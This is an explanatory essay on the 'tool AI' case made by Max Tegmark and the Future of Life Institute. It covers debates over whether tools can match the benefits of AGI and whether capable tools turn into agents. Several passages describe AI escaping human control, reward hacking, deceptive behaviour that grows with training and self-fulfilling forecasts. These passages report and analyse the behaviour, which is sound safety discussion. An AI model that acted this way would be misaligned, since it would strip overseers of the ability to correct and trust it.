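# Tool AI instead of AGI: the case made by Max Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute

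## What Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute mean by tool AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, uses "tool AI" to mean artificial intelligence that people can control and that helps them reach particular goals. He believes such tools can provide nearly everything people hope to get from AI. He wants companies and governments to build them as fast as safety standards allow, but not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) until someone can show how to keep it under control.

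Tegmark makes this case with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from powerful technologies. FLI's open letter of March 2023 asked AI developers to halt their largest experiments for six months. According to FLI's *Our Position on AI* (2024), more than 30,000 people signed it. The other main author of the case for tool AI is Anthony Aguirre, also a physicist. In 2024 and 2025, Tegmark was FLI's president and Aguirre its executive director. FLI's *Our people* page now lists Tegmark as founder and chair, and Aguirre as president and chief executive.

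AGI is a loose term, and Tegmark and Aguirre define it slightly differently. Tegmark uses the AI researcher Shane Legg's definition, which is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. Aguirre's stricter definition requires a system to perform roughly all human intellectual tasks by itself, at the level of experts or better. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a human deciding each step. For example, a system that compares flight fares, picks one and pays for it is an agent, while a chatbot that only answers a question about flights is not.

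Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. This can happen even if the system is neither malicious nor conscious. Tegmark gives the example of a person chased by a heat-seeking missile, who has no reason to care whether the missile has goals in any human sense.

### From a limit on computation to a definition of tools

The idea is older than Tegmark's name for it. Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, argued that nobody should train neural networks that outperform nearly everyone at a wide range of intellectual tasks. He proposed a hard limit on the computation used to train a network, at around the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 (roughly 10^25 operations), and another on the speed at which the network runs. He described systems within these limits as "inside the Gate" and expected them to yield nearly all the benefits people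 really want.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) took much the same view in its position page of 27 May 2024. It wrote that most of what people want from AI does not require runaway general capabilities, and it called for a moratorium on superintelligence of at least 15 years. Tegmark (2024) then called the alternative "tool AI" in *The Hopium Wars*. The essay, published that October, argued against the "entente" strategy favoured by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in which a coalition of democracies would reach powerful AI first. Tegmark called the race to get there a suicide race, because he argued that every side loses if any side finishes. On 12 November, at the Web Summit technology conference in Lisbon, he called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", as Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI* reported.

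Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* followed in March 2025. Its ninth chapter, *Engineering the future*, explains in some detail what a tool is. The essay's website presents it as Aguirre's own opinion, compatible with FLI's official position but not a statement of it. The wording has kept changing since. In November 2025 Tegmark spoke of "95% AI", according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025). In the FLI podcast episode of 11 May 2026, *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, Aguirre preferred "purpose-built" tools under meaningful human control.

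### The argument

Put as premises and a conclusion, the case runs:

1. AGI is nearer than the means to control it.
2. Tools can deliver almost all the benefits that people want from AI.
3. Regulators can tell tools apart from AGI, permit the tools and hold AGI back.
4. So countries should build tools now, and wait with AGI until someone can show that it is controllable.

The three adjectives Tegmark applied to AGI in Lisbon match the argument's premises. He considers it undesirable because nobody could control it, unnecessary because tools would be enough, and preventable because states can regulate it.

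The conclusion also depends on whether waiting is worthwhile. Tegmark thinks that another couple of decades without AGI would be worth it. Aguirre argues that people could still build AGI after a delay, but could not recover if they rushed and lost control. He concedes that waiting would do real harm, since some cures would come later. A reader who gives that harm enough weight can accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion.

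### Why AGI would arrive before control

Tegmark claims that AGI will come before anyone has solved the problem of controlling it. He cites forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but calls the exact year irrelevant as long as that order holds. Ten years before he wrote, most AI researchers thought that something like GPT-4 was decades away. By October 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus put a weak form of AGI at 2027.

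Tegmark expects that order partly because of how engineering has gone before. People built flying machines before mechanical birds, and he argues that they have likewise found it easier to build thinking machines than to understand brains. He also bases his case on the state of safety research. One route to safety is to control a system much smarter than its makers, for instance by formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has some property. The other is alignment, which means giving the system goals that match human interests and that it keeps even as it improves itself. In his view, most of what companies call alignment falls far short of this, because they train language models not to say bad things rather than not to have bad goals. He also expects the first AGI to be a hybrid of a language model and other software, such as long-term memory, code compilers and databases,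 and he thinks research on controlling such hybrids is too primitive to count as a coherent field.

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark challenges anyone who disagrees to publish an actual plan for controlling or aligning a hybrid AGI. He says that a company claiming to have a secret plan is lying, because if it lost the race, it would much rather see its rival's AGI under control than out of control. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a company that expects to win, or that thinks its plan would help rivals move faster, has a commercial reason to keep the plan secret. The challenge doesn't depend on this argument, but a missing plan is a reason for caution and doesn't prove that no plan will come. Some of the evidence was also thin in 2024. One reader of the paper on deceptive AI systems that Tegmark had cited judged that only two of its examples were relevant to the question.

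Aguirre's case is broader, because he thinks people could lose control even if the technical work succeeded. The 2023 essay starts with the technical problem that nobody has a method, even in theory, to make a system reliably care about what people care about. If somebody found one, a truly benevolent system would have to refuse harmful orders, which people do give, so its makers could not have both complete obedience and complete benevolence. If the system instead obeyed perfectly, its owners would hand over more and more decisions, in business, war or trading, because it decided better and faster than they did, and competition would push them to do so sooner. And if one company or state kept a superhuman system under control, every other power would see a mortal threat and try to seize or destroy it.

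Two years later, Aguirre (2025) developed the claim most fully in *Control Inversion*. He defines meaningful human control as people's ability to comprehend a system, modify its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that people could not control a superintelligence in this way, for three reasons. Control is adversarial, and humans would be the slower and less capable side. Even a perfectly aligned system would think too fast and too deeply for people to oversee it meaningfully. Finally, companies are building these systems in a race that encourages them to delegate more and take less care.

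Much of the argument about speed relies on an analogy. A human chief executive runs a growing company but experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's rate. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company lives through 400 hours, or ten forty-hour working weeks. In Clark's (2025) retelling in *Import AI 435*, this can end badly even if the staff mean well. They cannot wait for the executive, so they build procedures that bypass the executive until the company in effect runs itself. Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, found the analogy "quite persuasive". He added that such arguments are getting harder to rebut, because failures that Aguirre and others predicted for years, such as reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task), now occur in AI systems that people use.

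*Control Inversion* is about superintelligence, while the premise is about AGI. Aguirre connects the two by arguing that AGI would lead to superintelligence much faster than people commonly assume, because even modestly superhuman systems would have several ways to improve themselves. Tegmark had made a similar argument in a statement printed in the Future of Life Institute's November 2024 newsletter, *Tool AI > Uncontrollable AGI*. He said that a system better than humans at general problem solving is also better at AI research, so it can improve itself. If the transition from AGI to superintelligence took decades, people might manage the earlier systems by ordinary means, and the premise would be much weaker. Aguirre allows that developers might eventually achieve control with formally verified systems whose abilities they expand slowly and with extreme care, but he thinks this would require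 a near-complete reversal of current priorities.

### Two definitions of a tool

Tegmark defines tool AI as "AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific ...". AGI doesn't currently meet this definition because nobody knows how to control it. If a company found out how, its AGI would qualify, and Tegmark says the company could then make great profits from it. Whether a system is a tool therefore depends on what people know about it as well as on how it works, so an unchanged program could become a tool once someone proved that it can be controlled.

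Aguirre classifies AI systems by their autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), which he draws as three overlapping circles. The least troubling systems sit in only one circle. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. A small language model is general but can do little by itself and does nothing very well. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, is extremely capable, but only at that game.

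Systems in two circles have more uses and carry more risk. Aguirre's example is an "oracle", which is intelligent and general but passive, answering questions without taking actions. He would permit such systems, with major efforts to manage them. Only humans are now in the "triple intersection", where all three circles overlap. Aguirre places full AGI there too, and suggests reading the letters as "Autonomous-General-Intelligence". He wants to keep AI out of this region.

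In Aguirre's account, a tool can be dangerous but "isn't inherently unsafe". He compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. A chainsaw can take off a leg, but it has no purposes of its own, and rules about who may use it and how do much to make it safe. With the tiger, the danger comes from the animal itself.

The two definitions mostly agree, but they classify some systems differently. In his 2023 essay Aguirre mentions software built to break into a wide variety of computers, or to copy itself and evolve better ways of doing so. Such a program could be autonomous and highly capable while remaining narrow, which puts it outside Aguirre's triple intersection. Tegmark's definition still excludes it because it would not be controllable. Conversely, a full AGI with a convincing proof of control would count as a tool under Tegmark's definition but would remain in Aguirre's triple intersection, though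 Aguirre too would let people build it once they could guarantee its safety. Aguirre's definition is more practical for an inspector, who can test for breadth, skill and independence without first settling whether anyone could control the system. But he doesn't specify when autonomy or generality becomes "high", and he describes his categories as points on continuous spectra.

Tegmark and Aguirre both allow a tool to be general. FLI's position page refers to both narrow and general-purpose controllable systems, and Aguirre's oracles are general by design. He also wants developers to build systems from many parts, some of them ordinary software, that exchange messages humans can read and check. Such a system could be very general and very capable without any single part coming close to AGI.

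A tool can also act by itself. Tegmark's examples include autonomous driving and today's military AI. Aguirre requires the system to be "strictly controllable", by which he means two things. People should be deeply involved in what the system does and should not delegate key decisions to it. To the degree that it acts by itself, its makers must guarantee limits on its scope of action. A guarantee here means a probability for some event and a reason to believe that number, of the kind engineers give for other safety-critical machines.

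### Gordon Worley's objection

Soon after *The Hopium Wars* appeared, a reader named Gordon Worley raised with Tegmark a long-standing worry that AI built as a tool may be no safer than other AI, because gaining power helps a system achieve almost any goal and people can do great harm with a tool they fully control. Tegmark answered that he had defined tool AI as controllable. A system without a quantitative guarantee of control would fail the safety standards, so releasing it would be illegal. As with aircraft and medicines, the company would have to show that its product met the standard, rather than the regulator having to show that it was dangerous. For controllable tools that could still do great harm, Tegmark pointed to existing rules on who may use things like plastic explosives.

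Tegmark's definition did not satisfy Worley, who wrote that most people who hear "tool" think of a hammer, which does nothing unless somebody picks it up. He argued that the definition ignores agency and would include an AI that operated independently, as long as someone could control it in some unspecified sense. To him, "tool AI" seemed like a new name for what the field already called safe, aligned or controllable AI, which reduced the strategy to "build AI safely", without enough detail to act on.

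If a tool is controllable by definition, we learn nothing about any machine from the statement that "tool AI is controllable". But Tegmark's rule about the burden of proof would keep a system that nobody understands off the market, whereas today a company may release it unless someone shows that it is dangerous. A system would also need to be more than controllable to win approval. When another reader objected that a harmless super-assistant is one query away from writing catastrophic code, Tegmark agreed that reasonable standards would ban fully unrestricted assistants of that sort and allow more limited ones.

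Tegmark's definition of a tool excludes any AI system that seeks power, so evidence that a certain system does so cannot refute the case for tool AI. But each such exclusion leaves fewer systems that qualify, and the definition does not establish how many useful ones remain. Aguirre says that formal proofs of the kind he has in mind work today for quite short programs and simple properties, and no general-purpose assistant is a short program. If regulators required a real guarantee for every assistant, as Tegmark's answer to Worley implies, they might have to withdraw much of the AI that he wants to speed up. Aguirre's version would restrict current products less, because it requires guarantees only to the extent that a system acts by itself. In early 2025 he thought that most systems still left the important decisions to people, largely because the systems were not yet competent enough to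 be trusted with complex actions, and he observed that companies were already turning them into agents.

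## Would tools bring most of the benefits of AGI?

Tegmark gives mostly concrete examples of benefits that he thinks don't require AGI. In *The Hopium Wars*, he mentions the Nobel Prize that two Google DeepMind scientists had just won for AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. He expects self-driving cars to cut road deaths sharply and AI to speed up work on generating, distributing and storing energy, which would help to stabilise the climate. He also hopes for education that adapts to each pupil.

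The examples fall in different parts of Aguirre's diagram of autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold is extremely capable but narrow. A self-driving car is also narrow, but it acts autonomously. A tutor that can explain any school subject and work out why a pupil is confused has to be fairly general, and companies build such tutors on large language models. So it's easier to accept that tools are enough for predicting protein structures than for education.

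In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre claims that tools can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants". He argues that people have only begun to exploit the AI they already have, and that many of the best systems for speech, images and scientific prediction are narrow and stay well within his proposed limits on computation. He also wants AI to help experts rather than replace them. Better nuclear physics doesn't require an AI nuclear physicist, he writes, because "we have those". This last argument is weak because more researchers usually get more done, which is why universities still train nuclear physicists.

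### What waiting would cost

Aguirre thinks any enormous benefit that only AGI could provide can wait. He writes in *Keep the Future Human* that after a delay "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". He counts the later arrival of "immortality and the cure to all diseases" as "a real cost", but adds that even the best medicine would be of little use after a global war or the collapse of society.

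"Almost everyone" is true only if it includes people who have not been born yet. About 60 million people die each year, so about 1.2 billion would die during the couple of decades that Tegmark would accept without AGI. That is roughly one in seven of those now alive, and they would get none of the benefits.

Some rough arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Let *T* be the length of the delay in years, *N* the number of people alive, and *D* the number of deaths per year that AGI would have prevented and tools would not. Let *Δp* be the amount by which waiting lowers the probability that AI kills everyone. Counting only people now alive, and counting each death equally, waiting saves more lives than it costs if

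*Δp* × *N* > *D* × *T*.

Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If AGI prevented all of those deaths from the first day and tools prevented none, a 20-year delay would result in 200 million deaths. With 8.3 billion people alive, waiting would be worth it if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 2.4 percentage points. If AGI prevented every death from any cause, the threshold would be about 14 points.

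Both figures assume the best possible AGI and useless tools, so they overstate how much waiting must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. The reduction needed is much smaller for anyone who also cares about future generations. On the other hand, *Δp* is only the reduction in risk that waiting achieves, which is smaller than the risk itself. If researchers spent 20 years without learning how to control AGI and somebody then built it anyway, waiting would have gained little beyond those 20 years.

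The claim about benefits also affects the argument for waiting, because *D* counts only the deaths that tools fail to prevent. If tools get better, fewer people would die because of the wait. The same is true if AGI would do less for medicine than its builders hope.

### Javorsky on cancer

FLI's most detailed case for that last possibility is about cancer. *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (Javorsky, 2026) proposes a test for any hard problem. The first step is to ask whether a lack of intelligence is holding back progress. If it isn't, we should find out what is. If it is, we should ask whether current AI can already supply what is missing. On this test, a problem gives us a reason to build more powerful AI only if current AI can't. Emilia Javorsky, a physician who directs FLI's Futures programme, thinks that a lack of intelligence is not the main obstacle to curing cancer.

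Part of her evidence is historical. By some estimates, the time it takes medical knowledge to double fell from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days by 2020. Yet she says cancer mortality and annual drug approvals have hardly changed. When her father fell ill with oesophageal cancer in 2011, the five-year survival rate was 20%, and 14 years later it was 21.9%.

This is the weakest part of Javorsky's case. Oesophageal cancer is an especially bad cancer, and the American Cancer Society reports that the overall US cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991. The doubling times are also a poor measure of intelligence. In her summary of the essay, Javorsky reports that up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate. If so, much of the growth was not growth in knowledge.

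Javorsky is more persuasive about data. AI does best where the rules are complete or the data plentiful, and human biology offers neither. According to Javorsky, nobody can compute from first principles how a body will respond to a drug, since simulating one person for a week would take the age of the universe even if graphics processors covered the Earth. Researchers therefore have to collect data, and they have not collected enough. Hospitals designed electronic health records to maximize billing rather than capture biology, and 97% of the treatments that cure mice fail in humans. More intelligence does not help a system analyse data that nobody collected, a point that AI Nexus Daily's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026) also draws from her work.

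Time is another limit. Advocates of faster medicine often cite the nine months it took to develop a COVID vaccine, but Javorsky replies that COVID runs its course in two weeks while chronic diseases take decades. Researchers testing a drug meant to prevent relapse within ten years have to wait to see which patients relapse.

Incentives can also keep discoveries from reaching patients. Researchers found the antibiotic halicin with AI and validated it in 2020, but patients still cannot get it. Javorsky blames the market, where companies earn little from new antibiotics because doctors must use them sparingly to avoid resistance. Regulation can have a similar effect. A drug that works very well in 30% of patients may fail a trial that measures the average result, and so never reach those patients.

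Javorsky would rather spend the money on narrower systems that find drug targets, predict toxicity, detect tumours early and help run trials. She compares the US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion with a projected $540 billion of private spending on superintelligence in 2026. But investors who gave up on superintelligence would not necessarily put their money into cancer research.

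If she is right, tools will not cure cancer soon either. Her argument narrows the gap between tools and AGI mainly by lowering expectations of AGI. That is still enough to support Tegmark and Aguirre's claim, which is about how much people would lose by having tools without AGI.

### Where others agree and disagree

Several writers outside FLI share her diagnosis. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* makes the same point about instruments, institutions and real-world data, but concludes only that progress will be slower than Dario Amodei expects. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* adds that developers train most AI for drug development on laboratory and animal data, which imperfectly predict how drugs work in humans. Even a perfectly chosen drug would have to show a benefit in patients.

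Some of this agreement raises a problem for the tools that Javorsky favours. The interview in *AI After Drug Development* with Abhishaike Mahajan, who works for a startup that develops cancer therapies with AI, starts from the premise that a shortage of drug candidates is not what delays new treatments. If the premise is right, drugs discovered with AI, the first use on Javorsky's list, will also have to wait for clinical trials.

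The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *F Cancer*, agrees with Javorsky about incentives and agrees that it is a fantasy to expect the right algorithm to solve cancer immediately. But he thinks she underrates how much the algorithm matters. Many drugs fail because they work only in some patients and nobody understands biology well enough to say which. Marcus argues that beating cancer will require both economic reform and "deeper forms of artificial intelligence" that reason better about chemistry, physics and biology. He quotes David Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, who complains that current models learned human language rather than the language of chemistry.

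Marcus's objection matters more for FLI than its friendly tone suggests, because he doesn't say whether these deeper systems would be narrow or general. They can be tools if a specialised model of cells is enough, but if the work needs a system that can form a hypothesis, design the experiment and rethink the theory when the experiment fails, they start to look like what Aguirre wants to prohibit.

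### A world of tools in 2035

In August 2025, the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial uses of new technology, published *AI Pathways*, which describes what a world that chose tools might look like. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers interviewed experts and then wrote two scenarios for 2035, one about decentralised, defensive technology and the other about tool AI. In the tool scenario, people scale up controllable, often narrow systems that speed up science and other work, while humans keep making the judgements. Developers avoid building systems that are too general or act too independently.

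The scenario therefore assumes that societies can maintain this limit, and explores the possibility that narrow AI would bring many of the hoped-for benefits of AGI. It can make such a world easier to imagine and criticise, but it is not evidence that the benefits would come. Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents both scenarios as starting points for criticism and "not predictions or endorsements". The project is also not fully independent of FLI, since Aguirre was one of the experts who contributed to the tool scenario.

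The authors worked with Metaculus to turn milestones from the scenarios into questions, which forecasters can keep answering until 2030. In a separate Metaculus forecast, the median date for the first general AI system was November 2030, with a likely range from March 2028 to October 2036. If that forecast is about right, a world with only tools in 2035, as in the scenario, would need to have deliberately stopped short of AGI for several years.

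The experts liked the idea, but mostly as an interim step. When the Foresight Institute announced the project on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader was surprised that nearly every expert preferred the tool scenario, at least for the near term. In the reader's own survey on the forum, only one of 39 votes was for banning AI agents. A project member replied that people saw tool AI as "a great solution, but mostly interim", and might have reacted differently to a future locked in forever. This fits Aguirre's argument for waiting.

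### The case for general systems

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes the benefits people might miss while AGI is delayed. He expects AI to compress the progress biologists would have made in 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10. This would include treatments for nearly all infectious diseases, the end of most cancer and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan. Marcus calls the claim about lifespan deluded. But if even a modest part of the forecast is right, some people will die during a long delay who would otherwise have lived, and the option to build AGI later won't help them.

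Amodei acknowledges the obstacles that Javorsky describes. He lists slow experiments, missing data and human institutions among the limits on what intelligence can do, which is why he predicts a speed-up of about tenfold rather than something much larger. But he claims that intelligence finds ways around such obstacles over time. The gene-editing technique CRISPR, for example, came from a bacterial immune system that scientists had known about for decades before anyone saw how to use it, and more good researchers might have seen how sooner.

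Amodei is also explicit that he means a virtual biologist that chooses the questions, designs the experiments and directs people or robots in the laboratory, rather than a tool for analysing data. Such a system would be autonomous, general and highly intelligent, so the benefits Amodei describes would come from the kind of AI in the region of Aguirre's diagram that Aguirre wants to close off.

Javorsky's list of obstacles gives this view some support. She calls validating surrogate biomarkers the "highest-leverage technical problem in medicine". These are measurements that predict how a patient will fare, so that a trial need not wait years for the outcome. Validating them is a research problem, and so is finding a better substitute for mice. A problem can seem to need more time or data when it really needs a clever way to use less of either, and her test is liable to miss this. The best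 reply is that researchers cannot validate a biomarker without following real patients for years, however clever the idea behind it. The two sides disagree mainly about how much greater intelligence would help, and how soon.

General systems have also overtaken specialised ones in some fields. In 2024, Google DeepMind needed two systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, general-purpose reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard. The 2025 results weaken the point Aguirre made in March of that year, that the most capable systems are often narrow.

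### A mammogram and a theorem

Two results from 2026 show what each kind of system can do. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results of a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. For half of the women, AI software scored each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores. For the other half, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

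Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. In the trial's interim results, it also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference was not statistically significant. The results do not show how many lives the software saved.

On Aguirre's diagram, the software belongs in the circle for intelligence alone. It only reads mammograms, and radiologists make the diagnosis, although its score determines how many of them look at a scan. This is the kind of benefit Tegmark and Javorsky have in mind, and patients can have it without AGI. But narrow AI should do well at this kind of task, because hospitals hold huge numbers of old mammograms and know which women turned out to have cancer. The trial doesn't show whether narrow systems can also do the harder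 work of finding out why a tumour grows.

The invariant subspace problem required a very different system. An operator on a space is a rule that moves its points while respecting addition and scaling. In a space with a finite number of dimensions (at least two, over the complex numbers), every operator maps some smaller subspace into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether this is also true in the infinite-dimensional spaces used in quantum mechanics. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, proving that it is not. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the counterexample, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

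The result is consistent with part of Javorsky's case. Mathematics has complete rules and requires no tests on patients, so she would expect more intelligence to help most there. A program also checks every step of the proof, which is impossible for a new cancer drug, so people can accept the theorem without trusting the model.

The model is harder to place on the diagram. It is certainly general and intelligent. If it only received a question and returned a proof, it worked as an oracle, and Aguirre would permit it with care. But in *Keep the Future Human* he limits other general systems to "human but not superhuman level" and says that tools are probably manageable only while they remain "comparable in power and capability" to the leading systems of early 2025. A model that settles a problem mathematicians had failed to settle for decades is well beyond those systems. Training it almost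 certainly also took far more computation than the limit he proposed in 2023.

If this model doesn't count as a tool, the claim that tools can bring "almost everything" is no longer true of mathematics, and it may stop being true of other sciences where progress depends mostly on reasoning. If the model does count, the claim is much more plausible, because tools can then do original research at the highest level. But "tool" would then include a system that already has two of the three properties of AGI. A company could push that system towards the third by letting it choose its own problems and work on them unattended.

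## Can capable AI remain a tool?

People were arguing about that last step long before Tegmark adopted the phrase "tool AI". Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The institute was a small nonprofit that wanted any future AGI to have goals compatible with human values, and Karnofsky complained that it simply assumed an AGI would be an agent.

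His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one for the driver to follow or ignore. In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would score best on some measure, such as journey time. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains the result to a person. Programmers can usually separate calculating from executing, so Karnofsky thought they could build even an AGI that only calculated and explained. He called this a "tool-AGI", a term that is contradictory if tools are by definition less than AGI.

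He also answered some likely objections. A tool that lacked data could list what it needed and leave people to collect it. Self-improvement could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. If people built agents anyway to outrun their rivals, he thought security measures were the way to stop them. That last answer is close to what FLI now proposes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied that a machine that only makes suggestions is hard to program, though easy to describe in English. To solve problems that people can't, the machine needs a model of the world, a way to search for plans, a grasp of what its user wants and a way to explain its answer. Suppose it recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, and no doctor can check the claim. Its designers might then reward it for plans that people understand and accept. But a system that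 chooses explanations for their effect on readers is already acting on the world through those readers. Yudkowsky granted that a planner that never modified itself would avoid some of the difficulties, and he left open whether it might be the best design.

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* adds that when someone asks a planning tool how best to use their resources, the best plan may well be to let the tool act for itself, since it is one of those resources. The owner can refuse, but the advice might be correct.

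Karnofsky later moved partway towards his critics. In Open Philanthropy's 2016 *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he noted that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, may make it much easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Deep learning had also made it seem extremely hard to understand how a system reaches its answers. He now saw a greater risk that the tool approach wouldn't be feasible, though he didn't give up on it.

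### Gwern's two arguments

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that even if people could build tool AIs, agents would outcompete them, because agents earn more money and become more intelligent.

The economic argument is that the slowest step limits any process, so the better an AI gets, the more its owner gains by removing people. Suppose an AI needs nine hours for a job and a person needs one hour to check it. Removing the person cuts the total from ten hours to nine, which is hardly worth the risk. If a better model does its part in nine minutes, the job takes 69 minutes with the person and nine without, so removing the person makes it more than seven times as fast.

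In time, the checking can do harm. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Customers also want results more than advice. People who ask for directions, for example, want to reach their destination and would be glad not to drive.

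Gwern accepts that laws and fear of disaster may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but says the pressure to adopt them will always be there. Tegmark and Aguirre could agree with all of this. Gwern's argument shows that tools won't survive open competition, and they are asking governments to restrict that competition.

The argument about learning is more troubling for the tool AI case, because no law can change what makes a system learn well. An agent that has learned when not to act can match any tool, since it can always choose just to answer questions. It can do better where acting helps, in particular by choosing its own data. Suppose a drug becomes toxic at some dose between 0 and 1, and a system has to find that dose to within a thousandth. Testing doses at random takes on the order of 1,000 tests. If the system always tests the middle of the remaining range, each test halves the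 range and ten are enough, since 2^10 is 1,024. For an allowed error of ε, the number of tests falls from about 1/ε to about log₂(1/ε).

A system can also choose its computations, by looking again at the difficult part of an image or working longer on a hard question. It can choose its experiments too. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so a recording of its movements contains few, if any, successes to learn from. An arm that tries its best guess and then improves on it will learn to grip. AlphaGo became about as good as a professional by learning to predict the moves of human Go players, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

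But Gwern uses "action" very broadly. It includes a network's choice of which words in a document to concentrate on, which has no effect on the outside world. AlphaGo chose its own moves in millions of games, and Aguirre still uses it as an example of a capable, narrow and very controllable system. So the argument shows that intelligence benefits from freedom to choose, which is not the same as freedom to act in the outside world. The first requires the second when the most useful data lie outside the computer, in laboratories, markets or other people's machines.

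*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, makes the stronger claim that engineers cannot make a system docile just by wanting to, because training it to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. If that is right, a company that tries to build a better tool could end up with an agent.

### Tools that help to build agents

Tamsin Leake, a reader, told Tegmark that a benign assistant is one query away from catastrophe. She argued that somebody could use a tool that stays entirely under control to build an uncontrolled system.

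Tegmark's answer, that standards would rule out fully unrestricted assistants, is sensible, but it makes the standards much harder to write because an inspector would have to judge what people could make with the assistant as well as how it behaves. Skill at writing software is one of the main things customers pay for, and building an agent requires the same skill. The limits must also hold after users get the model. *Keep the Future Human* warns that once people can freely modify a powerful model, they can probably remove its safeguards, so Aguirre wants strong restrictions on what companies may release.

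*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that language models that plan well may be harmless by themselves but would give the first dangerous agents a head start. The post predicts that researchers would build agents despite a ban. It therefore suggests speeding up agents and slowing down planning tools, the reverse of Tegmark's policy, so that agents arrive while there is less for them to exploit. This strategy only makes sense if nobody can prevent agents from being built.

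Aguirre admits in a footnote that it may be hard to create an extremely general and capable system that people can't easily turn autonomous. He suggests training models to be deliberately weak at planning, or building oracles that avoid answering questions about what to do. Both would lack abilities that customers want.

### Composite systems

Aguirre's main alternative is to build capable systems from modest parts that exchange messages people can read. He credits the idea to Eric Drexler's "Comprehensive AI Services" and to the "Open Agency Architecture" of David Dalrymple and others. A system for designing drugs, for example, might have one part that predicts how molecules bind to a protein and another that searches the literature, while a chemist decides what to make.

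This design partly answers Gwern's argument about learning, since each part can choose its own data within a narrow field, as AlphaGo did. It answers the economic argument less well, because people take time to read the messages, and the parts could communicate more efficiently in a form that nobody understands. Aguirre says that human understanding should take priority, and concedes that such systems might require more engineering effort than a single huge network. He relies on limits on computation to offset this disadvantage. If nobody is allowed to train the huge network, the modular system becomes the practical way to build something powerful.

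The weakness is that the whole system can be far more general and capable than any of its parts. If its owner replaces the chemist with another program, the system may fall in the triple intersection even though every part would still pass inspection. Regulators would have to test the assembled system and retest it whenever someone changed it.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to keep agency out of the most intelligent part of an AI system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" made up of a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Developers would train it to explain what people say and do, rather than to imitate or please them.

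Even a system that only predicts can influence events. A forecast about an election may change how people vote, and a system rewarded for accuracy could learn to make forecasts that come true because it made them. Bengio and colleagues would therefore train the system on a fixed objective that doesn't depend on what happens after it answers. Users could also ask about an imagined world where the system doesn't exist. The objective has a single best solution, so training with more computation should bring the system's answers closer to the right probabilities and make it safer. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with evidence that current systems become more prone to deceptive behaviour as developers train them with more computation.

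Their answer to Gwern's argument about learning is that a system can design experiments without being an agent. Statisticians often rank experiments by expected information gain:

gain(*x*) = *H*(before *x*) − expected *H*(after *x*)

Here *H* is the uncertainty about which theory is true, in bits. With two equally likely theories, *H* is one bit. An experiment has a gain of zero if both theories predict the same result, and a gain of one bit if they predict opposite results with certainty. A machine can calculate this gain for thousands of experiments and give a scientist the list, much as Google Maps gives a driver a route. But real problems have far too many theories and experiments to go through, so the machine must approximate. A system that learns by trial and error may get further for the same money.

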